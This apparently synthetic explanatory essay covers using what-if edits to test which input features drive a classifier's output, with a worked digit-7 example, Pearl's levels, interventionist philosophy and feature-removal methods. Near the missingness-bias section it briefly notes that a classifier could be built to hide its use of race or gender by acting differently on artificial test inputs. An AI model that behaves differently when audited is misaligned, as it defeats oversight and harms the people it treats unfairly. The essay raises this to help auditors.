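# What-if questions as tests of which features drive a classifier's output

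## What-if questions about a classifier

A what-if question about a classifier asks what the classifier would output if a named property of its input were different. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal, loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", or emails into spam and non-spam. Suppose a classifier whose classes are the ten digits receives a small grey image of a handwritten 7. It assigns each class a score between 0 and 1, and the ten scores add up to 1. The class "7" gets the highest score, 0.98, so it is the predicted class.

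Someone looking at the image wants to know why the score for "7" is so high. She suspects the horizontal stroke at the top is the reason, since without it the figure would be little more than a slanted line, so she asks what the score would be if the stroke were not there. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee. An explainee who asks what-if questions also proposes an explanation and tests it.

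The stroke is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a person can name. Other examples are the slant of the 7, the thickness of the pen, the income on a loan application, and the word "dull" in a film review. The digit classifier takes in a grid of pixels, but few people could say anything useful about the pixel in row 6, column 11. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) also uses features that the person receiving the explanation might name herself. It describes the evidence for a 7, in a network trained on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), as an upper horizontal stroke and a lower diagonal one, neither of which a 6 has.

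### From a suspicion to a test

The explainee can turn her suspicion into a test in four steps.

1. She states a causal hypothesis, a claim that a feature makes a difference to the output, in a form that a new output could count against. "The horizontal stroke raises this image's score for '7'" will do. "The classifier knows what a 7 is" will not.
2. She derives what an edit to the image should do to the output if the hypothesis is right. With the stroke erased, the score should fall, and she decides beforehand how far it has to fall, say below 0.5.
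3. She makes the edit, here by painting the stroke's pixels in the colour of the background, and reruns the classifier: she feeds the edited image to the same unchanged program and reads the new output.
4. She compares the new output with the one she derived. A score of 0.15 agrees with the hypothesis and a score of 0.97 does not.

The steps form a cycle because she usually starts again after the comparison. If the new score is 0.97, she may ask about the diagonal next. If it is 0.15, she may ask whether half a stroke would have been enough. The highest score may also move to another class, perhaps "1", and this change of predicted class is called a flip.

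The hypothesis in the first step comes from what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. As Miller describes it, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. A score of 0.98 would be expected if the output depended on the horizontal stroke, but it would be equally expected if the output depended on the diagonal, on the sharp corner where the strokes meet, or on the empty space at lower right where a 2 has its base. Peirce distinguished forming a hypothesis from accepting it through experiment, and the rerun is the experiment.

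What-if questions can be answered without looking inside the classifier. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) explains that causal explanations in general need only the relation between inputs and outputs, because one can change feature values and watch whether the label changes. This method therefore works even on a classifier that a company offers over the internet without revealing how it was built.

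*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes an imagined exchange between a user and a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. The classifier has correctly labelled a picture of a fish. After asking for an explanation, the user worries that the background influenced the label more than the fish did. He removes the background, resubmits the picture and checks the new explanation.

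Weld defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can answer what-if questions about it, predicting how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Predicting the effect of a change is easier than predicting the output itself. For example, an explainee may know that erasing the stroke lowers the score without being able to predict the score of 0.98. For some simple classifiers, she could predict the effect without rerunning the program. If a program judges film reviews by adding up one weight per word, the sign and size of a word's weight show how omitting it would change the result. She could not read the effect of a change this way from the millions of weights in a neural network.

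### Other questions about the same output

People who want an output explained ask other questions too. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of them and discussed it with 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products. Four kinds of question in the bank matter for the 7, and they differ in what the person asking already has and what she is looking for.

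| Kind of question | Asked about the 7 | Given | Sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this? | Why "7"? | The output | The features behind it |
| Why this and not that? | Why "7" and not "1"? | The output and an alternative | What made the difference between them |
| What must change to get that? | What would make the output "1"? | A different output | A change to the image |
| What if? | What would the score be without the horizontal stroke? | A change to the image | The output |

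Miller draws on a large body of philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why P happened usually mean why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. P is called the fact and Q the foil. Weld gives the example of a classifier that labels a bird an indigo bunting. "Because it is blue" is a good answer if the foil is a chickadee, but a poor one if the foil is a pair of denim trousers, where the wings and beak would be more relevant. A what-if question requires less guesswork about what the person asking wants to know, because she has to say which feature she wants changed.

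The person asking still has to say what the feature should change to. *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (2019) distinguishes "What if the person is not sitting?" from "What if the person is standing and not sitting?" For the 7, the corresponding questions are "What would the score be without the horizontal stroke?" and "What would the score be if the stroke were wavy instead of straight?" A question that only removes a feature doesn't specify a replacement, so whoever makes the edit has to choose one.

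The third question in the table is the easiest to confuse with a what-if question, since both involve a changed input. Its usual answer is a counterfactual explanation, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines as the result of a search for the input x closest to the original input x₀ such that h(x) ≠ h(x₀), where h(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to x. The search is often restricted to plausible inputs. For a rejected loan applicant, the result might be "you would have received the loan if your income had been $10,000 higher".

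In a counterfactual explanation an algorithm chooses the change to the input, whereas in a what-if question the explainee chooses it and the unknown is the output. For the 7, the nearest image with another predicted class might differ from the original in a scattering of faint grey pixels and leave the horizontal stroke untouched, which would not help the explainee test her suspicion. If she erased the stroke herself, the predicted class might remain "7". That would answer her what-if question, but a counterfactual explanation can never provide this answer, because the search accepts only inputs that change the class.

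Researchers use the term "what-if" more loosely than this. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, count as what-if explanations both scenarios that a system recommends and scenarios that a user picks. To test a hypothesis, the user has to pick the scenario, since only she knows which feature she suspects. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that in work on explaining AI the word "counterfactual" often means a changed input with a different output, whereas in the theory of causation it refers to what would have happened if the past had been different.

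### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl shaped much of that theory's current form. He sorts causal questions into three levels, which Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, associates with the activities of seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing is about which things occur together. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. In his example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. For the digits, we could ask how often the classifier labels images with a horizontal stroke at the top as "7", and we could answer from a record of past inputs and outputs.

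Doing means changing something and watching the result. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that someone set the feature to x rather than found it that way. For example, we might ask what will happen to the scores for "7" if we erase the top stroke from the images in this pile. Past records are not enough to answer this. Pearl compares it to predicting what will happen if a shop doubles a price. Old sales figures are a poor guide because the price may have been high under quite different circumstances. The record of digits has a similar problem, since images without a top stroke are mostly images of other digits, which also differ from a 7 in many other ways.

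Imagining, the third level in Pearl's scheme, starts from something that has already happened. This image had the stroke and scored 0.98, and the question is what it would have scored without it. Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had the feature been x, given that the feature was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. In his scheme, information from one level is not enough to answer the questions of the level above it. Even a controlled experiment can't answer third-level questions, because nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it.

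The sources disagree on where an explainee's what-if question belongs. Miller groups what-if questions with doing. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) sorts typical questions about classifiers by level and puts "how would the output have changed if some feature had not occurred" at the third level.

The disagreement matters less for a classifier than for a patient. The person receiving the explanation can copy the image that scored 0.98, edit the copy and rerun the classifier. If the program has not changed and always gives the same output for the same input, the new score is what the edited image would have scored the first time. This avoids Pearl's obstacle, which is that the same patient cannot be treated twice from the same starting point.

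With an image, changing one feature raises the question of what else should change. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) asks how a classifier's prediction for a woman's face, which it had correctly labelled as a woman's, would have changed if the face had a beard. Answering this requires a picture of that face with a beard, but rerunning the classifier can't settle what else about the face should be different, because that is a question about faces. Likewise, a writer who left out the top stroke might also have drawn the diagonal more upright. The literature uses "intervention" to mean setting a feature to a chosen value while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it. A rerun answers the explainee's question only as well as her edit carries out such an intervention.

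### Why the answers explain

The philosopher James Woodward has argued that the purpose of explanations is to answer what-if questions. According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions.

Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ it receives: Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is nothing like a law of nature, but it shows what the height depends on, and so explains the height, if changing the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂ would change the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂.

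Philosophical work on AI has applied this account to classifiers. An explanation is then a general rule that covers the actual output and at least one contrasting output. Let b be the classifier and G the rule. G explains the output for an input X₁ if it gives b(X₁) to within some chosen margin, and also gives b(X₂) to within that margin for at least one other input X₂ with a different output. For the 7, G might be "Images with a slanted line score above 0.9 for '7' if a horizontal stroke meets the line at the top, and below 0.2 if none does."

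By this standard, the result of a single rerun is not yet an explanation. "Without the stroke the score is 0.15" gives the contrasting case but no rule connecting it to the original. Listeners often supply the rule without noticing. A loan applicant who hears that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan infers that higher income helps, and perhaps that it helps everyone. That inference may well be wrong, because modern classifiers can respond differently to a feature at different values.

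Rules that pass the test can still differ in how well they explain, which is usually called their depth. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a generalisation deeper if it can be used to answer more what-if questions. A rule about digits is deeper if it holds for more images or makes more accurate predictions. In the version for AI, it is also deeper if it holds for other classifiers. These measures alone would favour some useless explanations, such as a list of every possible image with its exact score. The list would contain no errors and cover everything the classifier can do, but nobody could learn anything from it.

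The list lacks abstraction. Woodward's example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. The same reasoning favours explaining the classifier's output by strokes rather than pixels. A rule about one exact set of dark pixels doesn't apply if the stroke sits slightly lower in the next image.

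It is disputed whether the account can justify this preference. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, doubts that its early versions could show higher-level explanations to be superior. She also objects that if more abstract explanations were always better, the best explanation of the pecking would be that the pigeon met "something stimulating", a term that covers red cards, food and a tickle on the chin. One reply is that a good explanation also leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the case, and food and tickling had nothing to do with the scarlet card. The digit classifier's equivalent of "something stimulating" is "it has the marks of a 7", which is true of nearly every image that gets the label and doesn't help someone who wants to know which mark to erase.

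## Changing one feature of an input

Suppose a drug has no effect of its own, but patients who take it recover faster because the attention they get raises their hopes. An experimenter who hands it out will see recovery follow and may conclude that the drug works. Woodward uses this placebo case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* to show that deliberately changing something and watching the outcome identifies a cause only if the change affects the outcome through the thing the experimenter meant to change. Similarly, when someone erases the stroke of a 7, the classifier's score may fall because the stroke is missing or because the eraser left a smudge.

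### Conditions on an intervention

Hitchcock and Woodward state four conditions that an intervention must meet to show whether a variable X affects a variable Y. For the 7, X is the presence of the horizontal stroke, Y is the score for "7", and the edit is the intervention.

| Condition | For the stroke of the 7 |
|---|---|
| Only the intervention sets the value of X | The edit alone decides whether the stroke is there, whatever the writer's habits |
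| The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X | The edit leaves no smudge, box or hard edge that changes the score by itself |
| Nothing that brings about the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X | The explainee does not choose which images to edit for a reason that also affects their scores, such as untidy writing |
| The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except any that lie between X and Y | The diagonal, the slant and the thickness of the pen stay the same |

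Some of this takes no effort. Once the explainee has painted over the stroke, it stays erased. She compares each image with its own edited copy, so untidy writing doesn't affect the result. It would matter only if she erased the stroke from untidy 7s and compared their scores with those of unedited tidy 7s. Erasing the stroke without leaving stray marks or changing the rest of the figure is harder.

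Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, applies Woodward's conditions to machine learning systems and is more optimistic. He argues that a bypass is impossible, because a change to the input can affect the output only through the function that the system computes. That is true if X is the whole input, but not if X is the stroke, because the classifier receives pixels rather than strokes, and painting over pixels can change other features too.

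Some features cannot be changed separately because they share inputs. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, lets one causal variable stand for a group of inputs, as the stroke stands for a group of pixels. But no input may belong to two variables in the same test, or nobody could change one variable while holding the other fixed. The horizontal stroke and the sharp corner where it meets the diagonal share pixels, so erasing the whole stroke also erases the corner, and the explainee cannot tell from the rerun which of them mattered. She could learn more by erasing only the left half of the stroke, which leaves the corner intact.

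The size of the effect is a subtraction. Let x be the original image, x′ the edited one, and f(x) the score for "7" that the classifier gives to x. The effect of the stroke is then

f(x) − f(x′) = 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83.

This follows the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the causal effect is the difference between the values Y would take under two interventions on X in the same circumstances. One intervention would set the stroke to "present" and the other to "absent". Since the stroke is already present, the original score can be used as the result of the first intervention.

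The phrase "in the same circumstances" is needed because the effect of changing one feature can depend on the rest of the input. The formula for the plant's height adds up the influences of water and fertiliser, so an extra litre of water always adds the same amount. A neural network does not simply add up its inputs. If the writer had also put a short bar across the middle of the 7, as many Europeans do, erasing the top stroke might lower the score much less, so the figure of 0.83 applies only to this image.

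The change in score may also be due to the particular way the stroke was removed. According to the encyclopedia entry, the most natural reading of "if an intervention removed the stroke, the score would be 0.15" is that every intervention that removes the stroke would give 0.15. If one way of removing it gives 0.15 and another gives 0.7, and both meet the conditions, the person asking for the explanation has to say more precisely what she wants to know.

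### Ways of removing the stroke

The simplest edit is to erase the stroke. Programs often do this by setting its pixels to zero, which works only if zero represents the background, as it does in MNIST. If zero represents black ink, setting the pixels to zero leaves a black stroke unchanged.

Even if the stroke is blanked perfectly, the slanted line that remains looks like a 1. This resemblance can lower the score for "7" because the ten scores have to add up to 1. Many classifiers compute a positive number for each class and divide it by the total. Suppose the number for "7" is 98, the number for "1" is 1, and the numbers for the other eight classes add up to 1. The score for "7" is 98/100, or 0.98. Now suppose that erasing the stroke raises the number for "1" to 554 and leaves the numbers for "7" and the other classes unchanged. The score for "7" falls to 98/653, or 0.15, and the predicted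 class changes to "1".

A flip may therefore occur because the classifier treats the stroke as evidence for a 7, or because it treats a bare slanted line as evidence for a 1. The edit meets the conditions in either case, since the figure looks like a 1 only because the stroke has gone. The explainee can tell the two explanations apart if she can see the numbers before the division. Otherwise, she can replace the stroke with something that leaves neither a 7 nor a 1, such as a row of dots.

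A program cannot simply leave the stroke out, because most classifiers need a value for every pixel. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examine 26 methods that explain a classifier by removing parts of its input, and find that three choices define each method:

- how it removes features;
- which behaviour of the classifier it examines, such as the score for one class or the size of the error;
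- how it turns the results of many removals into a summary of each feature's influence.

Someone who asks how one stroke affects the score for "7" has chosen a feature and an output, but not a way to remove the stroke. Covert and colleagues list fourteen ways to do it. For several of these, the output after removal is f(x_S, r), where x_S is the part of the image that stays and r is whatever fills the gap. Blanking the stroke sets r to the background colour.

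Another option is to fill the gap with an average, such as each pixel's average grey level across the training images. Many 0s, 2s, 3s, 5s, 8s and 9s also have ink near the top, so this leaves a pale grey band where the stroke was. If the score stays at 0.9, the stroke may be unimportant, or a pale stroke may be enough for the classifier. Blurring has a similar defect. Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove a feature, because the blurred region still depends on what was there, and large objects such as mountains remain visible.

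The explainee could also ask someone to redraw the digit without the stroke. This leaves no smudge, and the new image looks like something a person might write. But the new diagonal will differ from the old one in slant, thickness and position, and any of these may change the score. If the same person also redraws the complete 7, its score gives some idea of how much redrawing alone changes the score.

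A generative model, a program that has learned to produce plausible images, can instead fill the gap with something that suits the rest of the picture, leaving every other pixel unchanged. But the most plausible filling above a diagonal of this shape is often a horizontal stroke, so the edit puts back what it was supposed to remove and the score hardly changes.

This would be a failure if the aim is an image without a stroke, but not if the aim is to hide from the classifier whether there was one. Many of the methods that Covert and colleagues review pursue the second aim. One of them averages the output over all the ways in which the gap could be filled, giving more weight to the fillings that more often go with the rest of the image:

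F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here X is an image drawn at random, E stands for the average, and the bar restricts the average to images that match the original outside the gap. Suppose 70 per cent of these images have a stroke in the gap and score 0.98, while the other 30 per cent have nothing there and score 0.15. The average is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.73. The effect of the stroke is 0.25 by this method, compared with 0.83 by blanking.

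Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over what the missing part of an image might contain is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability. If f(x) is the probability of a 7 given the whole image, the probability given only part of it has to be such an average. The argument is sound for someone who wants to know how much information the stroke gave the classifier, but it does not make 0.73 the answer to "What would the score be without the stroke?" Someone who suspects that the stroke raises the score wants to know the score when the space at the top of the figure is empty, and an empty space also carries information because it rules out a stroke.

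The average is also hard to compute, because few images match the original everywhere outside the gap. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with pieces of other images chosen at random, whether or not they fit the rest. SHAP, a widely used program that scores features by removing them in many combinations, does this by default. For the 7, it would put the tops of 0s and 8s above a slanted line, producing shapes that nobody would write.

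Other methods train a new classifier that accepts inputs with missing features, or a separate one for each set of remaining features. These methods avoid replacing the removed features with strange values, but the person who wanted the explanation asked about the classifier that gave 0.98, so the rerun has to use that classifier.

### When the classifier reacts to the edit

Editing a photograph can affect a classifier's output separately from the feature the edit removes. In experiments reported in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), researchers blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. As the number of black patches grew, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one case from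 this work, in which the classifier mislabelled a picture of a flatworm whether the researchers removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection, which left the picture looking a little like a crossword.

The colour and shape of a patch can also mislead. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a classifier that often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse when researchers covered parts of the image in black. For classes such as sunglasses, the outline of the covered area was enough to suggest the object underneath. But the effect of a patch depends on the classifier, as grey patches did little harm to those whose training had included images with grey areas.

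*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Someone who judged those parts by how much the tumour score fell would wrongly conclude that they contained evidence of a tumour.

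Sridhar and colleagues call this systematic distortion missingness bias. They measure it by blanking random features in many inputs and comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after. The bias is large if, for example, the classifier labels half the original scans "healthy" but nine in ten of the blanked ones. Part of the shift could be legitimate, since some of the blanked patches will have contained tumours. But the researchers still found a shift towards "healthy" when they avoided blanking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

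There are several remedies, each with a drawback. More realistic fillings reduce the distortion but can introduce new artefacts. Retraining on images with gaps takes a lot of computation and requires access to the classifier. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a list, can drop patches from the list. Dropping patches comes closest to leaving a feature out, and in the flatworm example such a classifier either kept its prediction or gave a reasonable label for what remained. However, the method works only for classifiers of this type, and only for features that fill whole patches.

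Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and adjusts the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. If z is the list of raw class values for a blanked input, the corrected list is Wz + b. They choose W and b so that predictions for blanked inputs agree as closely as possible with predictions for the originals. For a classifier of the ten digits, W and b contain only 110 numbers in total. In tests on medical images, texts and tables, the correction often matched or outperformed remedies that take more computation.

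This correction assumes that blanking should leave the prediction unchanged on average, but the explainee is testing whether blanking the stroke changes it. The same correction applies to all blanked images, so it can remove a general drift towards one class without necessarily hiding the effect of a particular stroke. However, the corrected score is no longer the output of the classifier she asked about.

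The pattern of missing features can also reveal information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) analyses systems in which one program selects the features to keep and another predicts the class from them. The first program's selection can then act as a code, so that the second predicts the class partly from which features are missing.

More generally, training shapes a classifier's outputs on images like those in the training data, and its output on a very different image may be largely accidental. If x′ is such an image, f(x′) may be a poor guide to how the classifier handled x.

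One can reply that a classifier's behaviour on odd inputs is still part of its behaviour. The ResNet-50 classifies damaged pictures of worms as crosswords, and anyone who plans to use it on damaged pictures should know that. Baron's account of causes supports this reply. On that account, an input variable is a cause if at least one possible value of it would change the output while the other variables stay fixed, even if that value is far from the actual one or unlikely to occur.

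The reply correctly describes what the classifier does with the damaged picture, but it does not establish which feature made the difference. The edit removed part of a worm and also added black squares, so the change in output reflects both. The squares spoil the test because they give the edit a second way to affect the output. An odd image does not always have this problem. If an explainee gives the 7 a wavy top stroke, the result may be a figure that no one has ever written, yet she has changed only the shape of the stroke.

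Researchers who study the inside of neural networks draw a similar distinction. They overwrite values that a network computes on the way to its output and observe the effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such changes often put a network into states that it would never reach on ordinary inputs. Some of these states are harmless because later stages ignore what is unusual about them. Others produce the expected output through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Measuring how unusual a state is does not separate the two kinds, since both are unusual. This suggests that how strange or natural the edited 7 looks is not a reliable test of the edit. A control edit, which makes a similar change elsewhere in the image, is more informative.

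Someone could also exploit missingness bias to build a classifier that hides its use of race or gender, as Sridhar and colleagues point out. The classifier might respond one way to ordinary loan applications and another way to applications with obviously artificial values. An investigator who tested it on the artificial applications would see how it responds to them, but would learn nothing about how it treats real applicants.

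### One rerun for two kinds of question

In Pearl's terms, "What will the score be if I erase the stroke?" is a question about doing, and "What would this image have scored without the stroke?" is a question about imagining. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) says the second kind of question adds "all else being equal". The answers usually differ because a particular case has its own unknown circumstances.

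Suppose each litre of water adds 2 cm to the height of the plant in Hitchcock and Woodward's example, and each spoonful of fertiliser adds 5 cm. A plant that received 10 litres and 2 spoonfuls should be 30 cm tall, but this one is 34 cm tall. If the unknown influences average out to zero, we should expect a plant given only 6 litres and the same fertiliser to grow to 22 cm. But this particular plant would have grown to 26 cm with 6 litres, because it gained 4 cm from sources that the formula leaves out, perhaps a sunny windowsill, and would have had those anyway.

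Pearl's recipe for the second question has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the unknown factors from what happened, here the extra 4 cm. The second, action, sets the feature to its new value. The third, prediction, works out the result with the unknown factors held fixed. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the underlying causal model as having a probability distribution over its noise terms, with everything else in the model determined once those terms are set.

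*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple network as a chain of functions, each computing its values from the stage before, with no extra randomness inside. For a fixed input and a fixed intervention, only one output is possible. In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) treats the properties of the input, together with any random element the program adds, as the outside factors. If a digit classifier's program adds no randomness and the explainee has the whole image on file, she has nothing to infer, and the 0.15 from her rerun is the answer to both questions.

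This seems to conflict with Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence from one of Pearl's levels does not justify claims at the next. For language models, they class "If I change the prompt, how does the output change?" as a question about intervention and "Given this specific run, would the output have differed had the prompt been different?" as a counterfactual question. They think most counterfactual claims in research on the inside of these models rest on evidence from interventions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

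The conflict disappears because the two tests leave different things unknown. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual claim needs a structural model, which specifies how the variables depend on one another and what stays fixed. A researcher who overwrites a value inside a language model often has no such structural model. Language models also commonly pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs, and a new run does not show what the old run would have produced with the change. The explainee with the 7, however, changes only the input, and the program computes every step from there to the score.

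She loses this advantage if she cannot reproduce every part of the set-up. If the classifier uses random numbers, repeated reruns show the average effect of the edit, but she needs the same random numbers to find out what one particular run would have given. A bank's classifier may use a credit record that the applicant never sees. If he fills in a copy of the form on another website that lacks the record, the new output does not show what the bank's classifier would have given him. Even for the 7, the single rerun covers only one image, and Joshi and colleagues warn that a correct answer about one run does not carry over to other inputs.

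They also classify SHAP and similar methods as giving only evidence of association, because these methods do not intervene on the process that generated the data. Yet these methods change inputs and rerun the classifier, and in the same paper they count changing a prompt as an intervention. The two classifications are consistent if they concern different systems. Raising the income on a loan application intervenes on the classifier's input but not on the applicant's life, so it does not show how his savings or debts would change if he earned more.

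### Whether a classifier has causes

Buijsman thinks that the stroke cannot, strictly speaking, cause the score, although this section has so far treated it as a possible cause. He argues that a classifier is a mathematical function fitted to data by a training procedure. It is also a piece of software, which is a specification that many computers can carry out. Electrical events on a particular chip cause other events on that chip, but the classifier is not identical with the chip. It is a function, and nothing in a function can cause anything, because functions are abstract objects.

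He still uses interventions, however. The output depends on the input, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output, and he holds that this dependence can explain the output as causes explain things elsewhere. Such claims are awkward in pure mathematics because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so philosophers who ask what would follow if it were have to appeal to impossible worlds. With a classifier, one can run a copy of the program on another input. The copy gives the same answer as the abstract function, as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

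If the explanation doesn't rely on causes, we need another reason why the image explains the score and not the reverse. Causes would supply one because they run one way, but dependence between numbers may run both ways. Algorithms that search for counterfactual explanations, for example, start from a desired output and can return a single nearest input, so one could say "had the output been '1', the image would have been this one". Buijsman solves the problem by appealing to the order of execution. Any computer that runs the program has to read the image before it computes the score, and overwriting the score at the end would leave the image unchanged. He accepts that this solution relies on causation in the machines that run the program.

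Baron applies Woodward's definition of a cause directly to a model's inputs. He does not think that every dependence of this kind is causal. For example, he accepts that 13 would have had further factors if it had not been prime, but he does not count this as causation because he thinks mathematical objects cannot have causes. He and Buijsman therefore disagree mainly about whether a classifier is more like a machine or a mathematical object. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) takes a practical approach and treats the steps of a network's computation as a causal graph, without claiming that the network has learned anything about causes in the world.

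Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always give some causal information. If changing a set of inputs flips the prediction, that set is jointly a cause, even if it has more than twenty members. But these explanations cannot guarantee a complete list of causes, because a search for the nearest change can miss inputs that would flip the prediction only at more distant values.

In Baron's example, a bank rejects Alex's loan application, and he suspects that its classifier used his race. The bank has designed its measure of distance so that any change to race counts as further away than a change to income, savings or debt. Its explanations will therefore mention income or savings and never race, and all of them will be true. If Alex could change the entry for race and rerun the classifier, he could find out in one step whether race alone made the difference. If the result stayed the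 same, race might still matter, but only in combination with income. Baron calls such an input part of a cause, and Alex would have to change both entries to discover it.

Karimi argues that methods for explaining AI disagree because they neglect a common target, the true causal model of the system, and concludes that explaining AI is fundamentally causal discovery. He supports this with two theorems about six basic questions, which range from "What explains the distribution of the data?" to "Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?" According to the theorems, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, and it is also necessary because any other model will answer at least one of them wrongly.

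The theorem about necessity is weaker than it looks because it assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly its conclusion. Also, a model that is wrong about the data's distribution might still be right about the stroke. Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal that people can rarely reach, and concedes that he seems to exchange one hard problem for another. He adds that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they understand.

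For most what-if questions, the dispute doesn't affect what the explainee does. Buijsman, Baron and Karimi would all have her change the stroke, hold the rest fixed and compare the outputs, and Alex's complaint is equally serious whether race "caused" the refusal or the refusal "depended on" race. The dispute matters when the program malfunctions. Suppose a bug deletes the top rows of every image before the classifier receives it. Erasing the stroke then has no effect on the score. That is the correct answer for someone who wants to know why this device gave this output. On Buijsman's view, the result describes a faulty copy of the classifier, and the classifier as specified may depend heavily on the stroke.

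Karimi's position matters more in practice, because it can lead people to look for a causal model they may not need. To learn whether the income on his form decided the outcome, a loan applicant only needs to have the classifier rerun with a different income. If he wants to know whether a second job would get him the loan, he also has to know what else on the form the job would change.

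## What it means for a feature to determine a prediction

"The horizontal stroke determines the 7" can mean that the classifier would have given a different output without the stroke. It can also mean that the stroke alone would have been enough for the classifier to output 7. One claim may be true and the other false, just as a car needs fuel to start, but fuel alone is not enough. The table gives five readings of the sentence, each with a what-if question that tests it.

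| Reading | Definition | What-if question |
|---|---|---|
| The stroke is necessary in this image | Without the stroke, the output is no longer "7" | Would the output still be "7" if the stroke were gone? |
| The stroke is sufficient in this image | With the stroke and nothing else, the output is "7" | Would the output be "7" if only the stroke were left? |
| The stroke contributes to the score | The score for "7" is higher with the stroke than without it | How far would the score fall if the stroke were gone? |
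| The stroke decides between "7" and "1" | "7" scores higher than "1" with the stroke and lower without it | Which of the two would score higher if the stroke were gone? |
| The stroke does one of these things for sevens in general | The claim holds for all images in a stated set, or for a stated share of them | What would happen to each image in the set? |

### An example with four scores

The following scores are invented and differ slightly from those used so far. They are for a plain 7, which has a horizontal stroke and a diagonal one. The explainee has run the classifier on the whole 7, on each stroke alone, and on an image with neither.

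| Score for "7" | Diagonal present | Diagonal absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke present | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Stroke absent | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Suppose we count the output as "7" if the score for "7" is above 0.5. The stroke is then necessary in this image, because the score without it is 0.10, but it is not sufficient, because the stroke alone scores 0.30. The diagonal is also necessary but not sufficient, and the two parts together are sufficient.

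The stroke's contribution depends on whether the diagonal is present. Erasing the stroke from the full figure lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.10, a drop of 0.88. With the diagonal gone, erasing the stroke lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.05, a drop of only 0.25. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it by the difference between the two effects, here 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63. Without an interaction, the stroke would always add 0.25 and the diagonal 0.05 to the score of 0.05 with both erased, so the full figure would score only 0.35.

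Because the two parts interact, there is no obvious way to divide the score between them. Erasing the stroke lowers the score by 0.88 and erasing the diagonal lowers it by 0.68, and these drops total 1.56, more than the whole score. SHAP averages each part's effect with and without the other part present. It assigns (0.88 + 0.25)/2 = 0.565 to the stroke and (0.68 + 0.05)/2 = 0.365 to the diagonal, which add up to 0.93, the difference in score between the full figure and the empty image. But no edit in the example changes the score by 0.565, so the average is not the answer to a what-if question about the stroke.

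The four scores do not show whether the stroke decides between "7" and "1", because that also depends on the score for "1". Suppose "1" scores 0.01 for the full figure and 0.85 for the diagonal alone. Erasing the stroke then puts "1" ahead, so the stroke decides between them. If "1" had stayed at 0.01 while the score for "4" rose, the stroke would still be necessary for the "7" but would not decide between "7" and "1". The four scores also all come from one image, so they do not show anything about sevens in general.

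The answers also depend on the threshold of 0.5. When only the stroke is left, "7" scores 0.30 and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.70, so "7" could still have the highest score. Someone who asks only about the predicted class would then call the stroke sufficient.

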